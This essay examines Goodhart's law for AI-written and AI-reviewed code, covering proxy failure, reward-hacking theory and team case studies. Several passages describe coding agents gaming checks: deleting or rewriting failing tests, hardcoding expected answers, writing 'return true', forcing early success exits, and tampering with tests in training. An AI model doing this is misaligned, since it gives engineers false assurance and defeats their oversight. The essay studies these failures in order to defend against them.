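# Goodhart's law in AI-reviewed code: when passing tests and lint stop standing for what engineers want

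## What tests, linters and reviewers check, and what engineers want from them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but the law now applies to software because coding agents write a growing share of it. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and revises its work over many steps. It needs some signal of whether its work is right, and that signal comes from checks, which are automatic judgements of code that return a pass, a fail or a score. Most checks are tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, or rules in a linter, a program that inspects source code without running it and reports violations. Increasingly, another language model, called an AI reviewer, also reads the proposed change and comments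 on it, scores it, or approves or rejects it.

Engineers want software that behaves well on inputs nobody tried, keeps intruders out, fits the design around it and will be easy to change later. These qualities are hard to measure, so engineers use tests, linters and reviews as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. An agent that works until every check passes is aiming at the proxy, and engineers and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

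### A refund function that passes every test

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent for a function, refund(order, amount). An engineer has written three tests, and each starts from a fresh order on which the customer has paid 100. A refund of 30 should succeed, a refund of 100 should succeed, and the function should refuse a refund of 120. The agent produces this:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
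    if amount > order.paid:
        return False
    send_money(order.customer, amount)
    return True
```

All three tests pass and the linter reports no problems. But a customer who requests a refund of 60 twice gets 120 back, because the function compares each request with the payment and keeps no record of earlier refunds.

The code breaks an invariant, a property that must hold in every state or run of a program. Here the invariant is that total refunds never exceed the amount paid. If the payment is P and the refunds so far are r₁ to rₙ, it requires r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ P. The function guarantees only that each refund is at most P, so n refunds can pay out as much as n × P. The tests miss this because each one makes exactly one refund, and the two conditions are the same when n = 1.

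Intended properties are everything engineers want from a change, including its invariants. Engineers often blur this distinction by calling any quality they like an "invariant". The shop presumably also wants the function to refuse a refund of minus 50, ignore requests from people who do not own the order, and use the existing payments module instead of duplicating it. It presumably wants a colleague to be able to add a second currency without rewriting everything, too. The ownership rule could easily become an invariant, but there is no obvious way to turn ease of later change into one, because it is not a fact about any run of the program.

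The gap is the difference between how well code does on its checks and how well it has the intended properties. The refund function is a plausible patch, meaning it passes the available tests. A correct patch does what the engineers intended.

### From the agent's edit to the merge

The first checks run while the agent is still working. Anthropic's *Best practices*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, tells users to give the agent a check it can run. The check can be almost anything that returns a signal the agent can read, such as a test suite, a build's exit code, a linter, a script that compares output with a stored example, or a screenshot. The agent then "iterates until the check passes". Users can also install a script that blocks the agent from finishing while the check fails, although Claude Code overrides the block after eight refusals in a row. OpenAI's agent,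 Codex, also runs tests, linters and type checkers (programs that verify that each function receives the right kind of value), according to *Introducing Codex* (2025). Its standing instructions require it to run every programmatic check listed in a repository's AGENTS.md file, a text file of guidance for agents, even after a trivial edit.

A test checks one run of the program. The refund tests cover three runs, which leaves out every whole amount from 31 to 99 and every sequence of two or more refunds. A linter checks the text of the code without running it. It can flag an unused variable or a dangerous function call, and a team can add its own rules to catch problems a generic linter would miss. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* gives the example of a rule that rejects any database migration (a change to a database's structure) that drops a column without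 a step to fill in the replacement data. But somebody has to think of such a rule first, and nobody at the shop has thought of one about refunds.

When the checks pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the codebase. A continuous integration (CI) server runs the checks again on a clean machine, and then an AI reviewer reads the change. Anthropic's *Code Review* uses several agents to look for logic errors, security holes, broken edge cases and regressions in the context of the whole codebase. An AI reviewer can catch problems that tests and linters miss. For example, a model reading the refund function may well notice that nothing records the money already paid back.

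The reviewer may also miss the problem, because it can compare code only with intentions that someone wrote down or that it can infer. In the set-up that Anthropic recommends to Claude Code users, the reviewer starts afresh and receives the changed lines and the user's criteria, but not the reasoning behind the change. This protects it from the author's assumptions, but if the criteria just restate the three tests, they leave out totals. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. GitHub (2026) added support for AGENTS.md to its reviewer, Copilot code review, in June, so one sentence in that file about total refunds could reach both the agent that writes the code and the model that reviews it.

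The final step, the merge, uses the least information, since a merge rule depends only on whether the checks passed and how many approvals the pull request has. Until recently, an AI review ended in comments and a person gave the approval. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* still requires human approval by default, from a code owner, the engineer responsible for that part of the codebase. It also describes how a team can block merges based on the number of serious findings, and how the agent can address review comments and follow its own pull request through to the merge.

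In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic review to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. Days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that a Copilot approval can count towards the approvals a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and new commits cancel the approval. But judging by the two announcements, a team that enables the feature and requires only one approval could merge agent-written code that no person has read. When OpenAI launched Codex in 2025, it called manual review of all agent-generated code essential.

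Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that reviewers only skimmed many pull requests. After Anthropic adopted its AI reviewer, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure is itself a proxy because it counts comments, not defects, and it doesn't measure what human reviewers do besides finding bugs.

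### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy. Each tended to target the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income, hoping to control inflation through it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust caused some of the damage, but according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person encyclopedia entry reposted on a blog, the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it more or less as a joke, and in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data* he calls it "a throwaway line in a speech".

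The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim. Goodhart described a tendency, which leaves open how fast and how far a relationship decays. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the collapse, ranging from the selection of noise to deliberate gaming.

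The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed a similar law, possibly before Goodhart. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) argued that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the harder people will try to falsify it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. Campbell goes further than Goodhart's sentence by arguing that relying on an indicator can damage the activity being measured as well as the indicator.

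His best illustration compares Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. In the text reprinted as Campbell (2011), he points out that people trusted the census but doubted the votes, even though the vote count had far more elaborate safeguards. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, which gave people reason to corrupt them, while for decades hardly anyone in politics had used the census for anything. He admits that evidence of this kind is mostly anecdotal.

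### Why a pass means less once the agent has aimed at it

Campbell made the same point about school tests, which he considered valuable indicators as long as teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. Software tests are similar. Suppose a programmer writes the refund function from a description alone, and a colleague then runs three tests that the programmer has never seen. Passing them is good evidence that the function works, even though they cover only three amounts, because the programmer most likely passed by understanding refunds and so probably handled the other cases too. Tests kept from the author and used only to judge the result are called held-out tests. A coding agent in its loop works with visible tests, which the author can run while working.

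Suppose an agent can run the tests, read the failure and try again. A first draft without any comparison fails the third test because it allows a refund of 120. The agent could fix this by keeping a running total, or by adding a single line that compares the amount with the payment. Both fixes make the test pass, so a second possible explanation for the pass is that the agent stopped at the first version that fitted the three cases.

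The effect can be large even if the agent learns nothing from its failures and starts afresh each time. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and that correct code always passes. On an easy task, each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing. On a hard task, the chances are 2% and 4%. With one attempt per task, about 91 tasks end in a pass, and the code is correct in 82 of them, or 90%. If the agent retries until something passes, all 200 end in a pass, but the code is correct in only about 94 of the easy tasks and 33 of the hard ones, 127 in all, or 64%.

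Retrying helped by giving the team 45 more correct functions, but it also added 64 more faulty ones, and the test report doesn't distinguish between them. Hard tasks that used to fail now pass the tests. Real agents do read the failure messages, which can raise or lower these figures, depending on whether a message leads to the underlying mistake or only to the case that exposed it.

### Training, searching and managing

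Optimisation pressure is how hard a process selects for a high score. It can come from more attempts, more search or more training, or from the people in charge.

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at many tasks and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used this method on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind the first version of Codex, partly so that it would rerun tests until they passed. OpenAI's announcement does not state whether passing tests earned the reward. When it does, training strengthens any habit that gets tests to pass, good or bad, and the model carries that habit into every codebase it later works on.

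An agent can search for code that passes a check without any change to the underlying model. It tries, looks at the result and tries again, or it produces many candidates and keeps one that passes. In 2021 OpenAI tried a language model, also named Codex, on 164 short programming problems. InfoQ (2021) reported that the code passed the unit tests on 28.7% of the problems with one attempt per problem, and that at least one solution passed on 77.5% with 100 attempts. InfoQ called those solutions correct, but passing the tests was the only criterion. Held-out tests keep their value under this kind of search, provided that nobody uses them to choose among the candidates.

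Managers can also turn a check into a target without changing the model or the loop. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests that teams track how often agent-written changes pass CI on the first try. This is a sensible number to watch, but making it a quota would reward engineers for giving agents easy tasks and keeping the tests lenient. Campbell describes the same problem at an employment office, where staff rated on the number of cases they handled rushed their interviews, and staff rated on placements concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. A common quota in software is test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, a newsletter essay, observes that high coverage doesn't ensure thorough testing when the same lines need testing for many properties. The refund function's three tests, for example, execute every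 line but are not thorough.

Nobody cheated in that example. The essay distinguishes a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which people game the number, from a strong version, in which pursuing the number far enough does harm even when people are honest. When an AI system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, this is called reward hacking. An agent is reward hacking if it deletes the test for 120, or if it writes a function that recognises 30, 100 and 120 and returns the expected answers. Campbell gives a human equivalent, in which teaching contractors in Texarkana were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test and taught them the answers to its questions. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was a better score on that test.

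A remedy for reward hacking may not help with the faulty refund function, which merely fails a case that nobody tested. For example, Anthropic recommends a script that blocks edits to test files while an agent fixes a bug. That script would protect the test for 120, but the function would still allow the second refund of 60.

### Five views and four questions

The most pessimistic view is that any check fails once it becomes the target, however good it was before. Many engineers instead blame weak checks and expect better tests and linter rules to solve the problem. Advocates of formal methods would state invariants such as the refund rule mathematically and prove that the code obeys them. Others rely on AI reviewers to judge what the tests leave out. Still others think some of what engineers want can't be written as a check.

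Much of the disagreement is about empirical questions. Does the gap between what the checks measure and what engineers want shrink as models improve, or does optimising harder for the checks widen it again? Are an AI reviewer's judgements independent of the tests and of the model that wrote the code? Does code that passes satisfy the people who maintain it, and does it work reliably in use? Do automated measures in other fields drift from their goals in the same way?

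## The case that any check fails once it becomes the target

The pessimists argue that a check, however well written, always measures something slightly different from the goal, and that an agent working hard enough to pass it will end up in cases where the two differ. Better tests change which cases those are but do not eliminate them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the most careful version of this argument, describing four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together, but some only inflate the score, while others make the software worse.

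### Selecting for a high score also selects for luck

Picking the option with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for whatever else raised the score. This is the regressional effect, and an imperfect measure is enough to cause it. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a function and a script scores each one on a random sample of inputs. The top-scoring version is probably good, but the sample probably also happened to suit it.

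Let V be the true quality of a version, E the error in its score, and U = V + E the score itself. Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, so that a negative V just means below-average quality, and write σV² and σE² for their variances. The expected quality of a version that scores u is then

u × σV² / (σV² + σE²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, so it is one half when quality and error both have a variance of 1. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation of the score U is √2, or about 1.4, so the winner scores about 3.5. Its expected quality is half that, about 1.8. A score of 3.5 is much more likely to come from quality and error of about 1.8 each than from quality of 3.5 and no error.

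More searching makes the overestimate larger. With 10,000 versions, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. That is still more than 1.8, so the team gains from the extra search, and the highest-scoring version is still the best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant correctly call the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as the easiest of the four to beat: "just use Bayes!" In this example, that means halving the score. A team that doesn't know the variances can instead run the winner on held-out tests, because the error on these fresh inputs played no part in the team's choice.

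A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional effect doesn't feel like part of the original law, and that including it makes any definition of Goodhart's law very broad. The objection seems right, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapses, and in this example half of every extra point is still a real gain.

### What a pass is worth

Most checks on code return a pass or a fail, which changes the arithmetic. Suppose that every correct patch passes the tests and that 5% of wrong patches pass too. If a share p of the agent's attempts are correct, the share of passing patches that are correct is

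p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

Suppose a test suite passes every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones. On a task where the agent gets 40% of its attempts right, 1,000 attempts produce 400 correct patches and 30 wrong ones that pass, so a passing patch has a 93% chance of being correct. On a task where the agent gets 2% right, 1,000 attempts produce 20 correct patches and 49 wrong ones that pass, so the chance falls to 29%.

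Now let the agent retry until the tests turn green, starting afresh each time. On the hard task a single attempt passes about 7% of the time. Ten attempts give a 51% chance of at least one pass, and an agent with no limit on its attempts is certain to get one eventually. The patch that ends the search still comes from the same pool of passing patches, though, and 29% of that pool is correct. Retrying guarantees a pass and leaves the odds behind it where they were. (In the earlier example with 200 tasks, retrying lowered the overall share of correct passes because it brought many more hard tasks into the total.)

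The team could try to make up for the low success rate with stricter tests. To raise the share of passing patches that are correct on the hard task from 29% to 93%, the tests would have to let through about one in 650 wrong patches instead of one in 20.

### Scores outside the usual range

The extremal mechanism is more damaging. People trust a proxy because it tracked the goal over the range of values they had seen, and a strong search goes beyond that range. Suppose a team ranks versions of an account-balance function by running time. Among ordinary versions, which take between 80 and 200 milliseconds, the faster ones tend to be better designed, since they query the database once instead of in a loop. Then the agent finds a version that takes 2 milliseconds because it returns yesterday's balance without querying the database.

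Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a proxy can stop tracking the goal. The proxy may be a simplification whose errors were too small to notice in ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship between proxy and goal may change at some point, as when wind too strong for a gauge makes its readings too low. The balance function is an example of the second, because below a certain running time the only way to make it faster is to have it stop doing the work.

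A small change to the scoring example turns a harmless effect into a harmful one. Suppose that one version in 1,000 sets off a bug in the scoring script and receives a score of 10, although its quality is 0. The figures are averages:

| Versions tried | Winner's score, no bug | Winner's quality, no bug | Winner's quality, with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
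| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With the bug, extra search helps at first and then erases the entire gain. A team that tried 10 versions and then 100 would see an improvement and might reasonably conclude that it should search harder. *Embedded Agency* argues that the extremal mechanism is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp and typical outputs show no sign of it.

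The difference between the two columns is how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a general version of this. Whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow larger, and harm is more likely when the tail is long. Engineers can therefore ask how wrong a check's worst mistakes are, as well as how accurate it is on average. A test suite with one exploitable bug may be right nearly all the time and still have a very long tail.

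### Forcing a number up without its cause

In code that people write, high test coverage often goes with reliable software. One plausible reason is that careful programmers test widely and also make fewer mistakes, so coverage reflects their care. If a team notices this pattern and tells its agent to reach 90% coverage, the coverage comes from the instruction instead of from care. The agent can meet the target with tests that call every function but never check the results.

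A limit on function length has the same weakness. Programmers who understand a problem tend to divide it into small pieces, and a linter can enforce a limit of, say, 20 lines per function. An agent can meet that limit by cutting a 200-line function at every twentieth line and passing the same dozen variables from each piece to the next. The code then passes the linter but is harder to follow than before.

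Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism causal, because someone intervenes on the measure in a way that bypasses whatever linked it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models that learn from an automatic scorer, gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. The intervention can also target a step between the goal and the measure. If sound code leads to fewer crashes, and fewer crashes lead to fewer entries in an error log, an agent can keep the log empty, whether or not the code is sound, by wrapping every call in a handler that suppresses errors.

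A check can fail this way even when the measure is free of noise and the team's theory of software quality is correct. The team was right that careful work produces coverage, but it tried to improve the code by raising coverage. If it had instead used coverage to choose between two existing libraries whose authors had never heard of its target, higher coverage would probably still have indicated more careful work. Campbell had a similar worry about indicators in public policy, which suggests that a simple precaution for engineering teams is to keep some measures only for observation and never tell the agent to improve them.

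### When the agent acts on the check

Manheim and Garrabrant call the collapse adversarial when it comes from an agent whose goals differ from those of the people relying on the measure. Reward hacking by a coding agent is an example. Besides deleting a failing test or recognising its inputs, the agent can loosen the test's comparison or make the program exit with a success code before any test has run.

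The difference in goals can exist from the start, or the incentive can create it. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the second possibility with a story from colonial India, which they treat as only supposedly historical. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, so some people began to breed cobras. In their simple model of this, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the authorities' metric. Rewarding an AI model for passing tests during training plausibly changes its goals in a similar way. Like the cobra breeders, a coding agent that earns credit for every linter warning it removes could earn more by putting plenty of warnings in its first drafts.

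*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The objection has some merit for software, because deleting a test and writing code that recognises its inputs both count as adversarial, yet making test files read-only prevents only the first. The word also suggests malice, which isn't required, since training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward.

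In 2022 this mechanism was partly hypothetical. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not account for it because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold once models were. Coding agents have since become capable of them. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that agents in training tampered with tests or looked up the original fix online.

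### Rewards that rank agents in opposite orders

The four mechanisms describe how a proxy can fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is certain not to. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function gives every policy an average score, J. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that the pair ranks in opposite orders:

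J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

Moving from B to A then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. A tie in the proxy between two policies does not by itself make the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair, even when the true reward prefers one of the policies.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never raise its proxy score by doing something the owner values less. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy can safely leave things out as long as, together, they matter no more than any single thing it counts. Few test suites could meet that standard, because engineers want many things that nobody tests.

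The main theorem concerns policies that involve chance. The tests described earlier pass every correct patch and a few wrong ones. Compared patch by patch, passing and correctness are an unhackable pair, because a wrong patch can never score higher than a correct one. But an agent doesn't write the same patch every time. Suppose agent A always writes a wrong patch that passes, while agent B writes a correct patch 60% of the time and a wrong patch that fails the rest of the time. The pair is now hackable, because training that rewards passes would favour A, even though only B writes correct patches.

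Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies is broad enough, every imperfect proxy can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. A set is broad enough if it contains an open set, which is some policy together with every slight adjustment of its probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, with weights given by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The policies can be pictured as points on a map and each reward as a hillside with a constant slope. Unless the two hillsides slope in exactly the same direction, some step leads up one and down the other, and a broad set always includes such a step. Keeping only the policies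 that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

The assumption excludes finite sets of policies, such as 20 finished patches from which a team picks one. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove instead that there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that second theorem, which fails if the policies all lie on one line of the map. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that isn't constant either agrees completely with the true reward or reverses it. The corrected theorem still shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, so a team has no guarantee that its own tests are one.

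It is less clear which theorem covers the training of a coding agent. Training adjusts a model's probabilities in small steps, which seems to fit the broad set. But a model has far fewer parameters than there are situations it could meet, so the policies it can reach may not contain an open set. For such infinite sets, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't, but they don't settle the general question.

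They also call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find the troublesome policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score badly on the dishes and very well on the true reward. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as the model before training. By that standard, if the original model writes correct patches 40% of the time and the one that scores best on the tests does so 50% of the time, the tests are not hackable, even if the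 model also learned ways to exploit them. Most engineering managers would probably care more about Laidlaw's definition.

### Effort moves to what counts

Economists reached a similar conclusion three decades earlier about employees, even those who don't cheat. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, where the burden on the worker depends on total effort across all of them. Higher pay for one task makes the worker try harder but also draws attention away from the other tasks. If an employer pays by the piece and can't easily measure quality, the worker produces more pieces of lower quality. If the employer can enforce quality, the worker may neglect the machines instead.

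The model recommends that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for every task that competes with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. Critics of performance pay for teachers had made the same argument about test scores, fearing that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills in the exam.

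Some of the same pressure should apply to a coding agent, which doesn't get tired but has limited time and text. The more steps it uses to get a test to pass, the fewer it has left for finding out how the payments module works. The equivalent of a fixed wage might be imitation learning, one of the alternatives Skalse and colleagues suggest, in which the model is trained on examples of good code and gets no reward for passing tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, which is easier to adopt, is to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. A team could let one agent work against the tests and give a second agent, with no tests to satisfy, the job of keeping the design in order.

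In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that gives an extreme version of this argument. They assume that every good feature requires resources, that resources are finite, and that the proxy counts only some of the features. Maximising the proxy then drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. For software, this would mean code that passes every test and is as hard to read and change as code can be.

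Neth points out that the theorem describes only where optimisation ends up, not how fast it gets there, and that the end point need not be worse than the start. In his example, there are two goods, x and y, with resources limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Maximising the proxy gives x of about 4.25 and y of 0. For someone who began with 3 of each good, the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but for someone who began with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to about 4.25. A team whose code was poor to start with might therefore end up with better code overall by optimising hard for tests, even if readability becomes as bad as it can be.

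### No fixed reward

The Qwen Team argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than finding one, the reverse of what computer scientists long took for granted. Models now produce complicated solutions easily, but it is still hard to tell whether a solution does what the user wanted. Users often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. Any verifier therefore works from an approximation of the user's intent, and training teaches the model to exploit the places where that approximation is wrong.

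The team judges a verifier by its scalability, faithfulness, and robustness. A scalable verifier produces verdicts cheaply enough for training. A faithful one reflects much of the user's real intent. A robust one stays reliable on unusual or hostile inputs and against a model that keeps improving. The team thinks most existing methods meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they capture only a small part of the user's intent. Language models acting as judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

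The paper also distinguishes reward hacking from faults in cases the tests don't cover. Adding tests reduces those faults, but hacking depends on which exploits the agent can find, so it can grow as the model improves even if the tests stay the same. The Qwen Team therefore concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier alongside the model.

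Parts of the argument are overstated. The paper calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation, but it cites Skalse and colleagues, who say their results don't guarantee hacking. It also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. The theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right answer about every possible program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular refund function never pays out too much.

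The conclusion is also milder than the claim that any check fails. It applies to fixed rewards, and the team's remedy is a verifier that changes. In its own training runs, a monitor that the team kept updating with newly discovered shortcuts made hacked passes rare. This may only postpone the problem until the developers fall behind, but then failure would depend on whether they keep up with new shortcuts and would not be inevitable.

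### A gap that must exist can still be small

The theoretical case establishes that some gap between checks and goals will exist and that more pressure can widen it, but not how wide the gap is for any real test suite. Skalse and colleagues treat a pair of rewards as hackable whether the difference between the two policies is catastrophic or negligible, and they suggest that later work might ignore differences below some threshold. The regressional formula gives a size only once someone supplies the two variances, and the damage in the table of scores depends entirely on an invented rate of one bug in 1,000.

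By the formula for passes, a fixed set of tests becomes more trustworthy as models improve, as long as wrong patches don't become more likely to pass. Suppose a better model gets 90% of its attempts right instead of 40%. If 5% of its wrong patches still pass, a patch that passes now has a 99.4% chance of being correct, up from 93%. The same tests may become useless for training, because a model that nearly always passes gets almost no signal from them. The Qwen Team counts this kind of saturation as a failure, but it isn't a problem for a team deciding whether to merge a change.

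A pass would mean less than it did before only if the share of the better model's wrong patches that pass rose from 5% to more than 67%. A rise that large is conceivable. As a model stops making the mistakes that tests catch easily, more of its remaining mistakes are ones nobody thought to test for, and training against the tests removes exactly the failures they can detect. The size of the rise depends on the model, the tests and the training, and none of the theorems quantifies it.

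## The case that better tests and linters can close the gap

The number of wrong patches that pass depends on the tests as well as the model, and a team can change the tests. Many engineers therefore see a failure like the double refund as a fault in three tests. Once someone adds a check for the case they missed, it runs on every later change with almost no extra effort. Reading code doesn't get faster in the same way, because the thousandth pull request takes as long to read as the first. Agents can also write checks, so a team might improve its checks faster than its engineers could read the code.

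### Two teams that rarely read the code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI used Codex to build an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team grew from three engineers to seven. In five months it merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase reached about a million lines. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. Human review of pull requests is optional, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing.

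The team relies on strict rules about structure. Within each business area, code belongs to one of six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Custom linters, also written by Codex, reject code that breaks these rules. With a similar rule, the shop could stop an agent from writing code that sends money without using the existing payments module.

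The linters also enforce what the team calls "taste invariants", which are mostly rules about how code is written, such as naming conventions, a maximum file size and a standard structure for log entries. The error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. When a review comment or a user's bug report reveals a missing rule, the team adds it to the documentation, and to the linter if that isn't enough. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Now background agents look for code that breaks the team's principles and propose small fixes, most of which take less than a minute to review.

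McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a stricter system at StrongDM, a company that makes security software. His three-person team forbids people to write or review code. The agents didn't get far until the team added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. One was to write `return true`, which McCarthy calls "a great way to pass narrowly written tests". An agent could also rewrite a test to match the code.

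The team responded by using scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also has working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and the login service Okta, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

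The programmer Simon Willison visited the StrongDM team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), he compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but works well. He is surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code, and he objects to the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, and Willison finds the method far less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer.

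The satisfaction score also depends on an AI judge, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that the judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. The score is also a fraction, which suits some requirements better than others. If one scenario in 1,000 ends in a double refund, satisfaction could be 99.9%, but any customer who learned how to trigger the double refund could do it repeatedly.

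In *Harness Engineering*, published on Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler (2026) writes that all of OpenAI's measures serve internal quality and maintainability, and that "verification of functionality and behaviour" is missing. This is slightly unfair, because Lopopolo describes agents that start the application, reproduce a reported bug and record a video of the fix. But he says little about how the team checks that a new feature does the right thing. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

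Both accounts come from the teams themselves, and neither gives a defect rate. They show that a team can ship software this way, which many engineers would have doubted a year earlier, but they don't show that the gap is small. Lopopolo himself says nobody yet knows how the design of a fully agent-written system holds up over years.

### Stronger checks for the refund function

The simplest way to strengthen the shop's tests is to add cases. A fourth test could request a refund of 60 twice and expect the second request to fail. The agent could pass it by keeping a running total, but it could also mark the order as refunded and refuse every later request. A customer who returned two items on different days would then get money for only one of them. A fifth test could rule this out by requesting two refunds of 30 and expecting both to succeed. Each new case rules out some wrong implementations,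 but an engineer has to think of it first.

In property-based testing, the engineer writes a general rule and a program generates the cases. This test makes five random requests on each of 1,000 fresh orders:

```python
def test_random_refunds():
    for _ in range(1000):
        order = new_order(paid=100)
        total = 0
        for _ in range(5):
            amount = random.randint(1, 120)
            allowed = total + amount <= 100
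            assert refund(order, amount) == allowed
            if allowed:
                total += amount
```

The rule is that a request succeeds exactly when the total refunded stays within the payment. The faulty function will almost certainly fail this check. Even with only two requests per order, about 35% of random pairs would expose it. A function that refuses every refund also fails, although it never breaks the invariant about total refunds. Catching it matters because an agent can satisfy many safety rules by doing nothing.

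But the requests run from 1 to 120, so the test never tries minus 50. Suppose the agent adds a running total, and the payment provider ignores negative amounts. A customer who requests a refund of minus 50 brings the total down to minus 50 and can then collect 150. The engineer could widen the range, but the test would still make requests one at a time, so it would miss a fault that appears only when two arrive at once. Random cases are always a sample, which is one reason some engineers prefer proofs.

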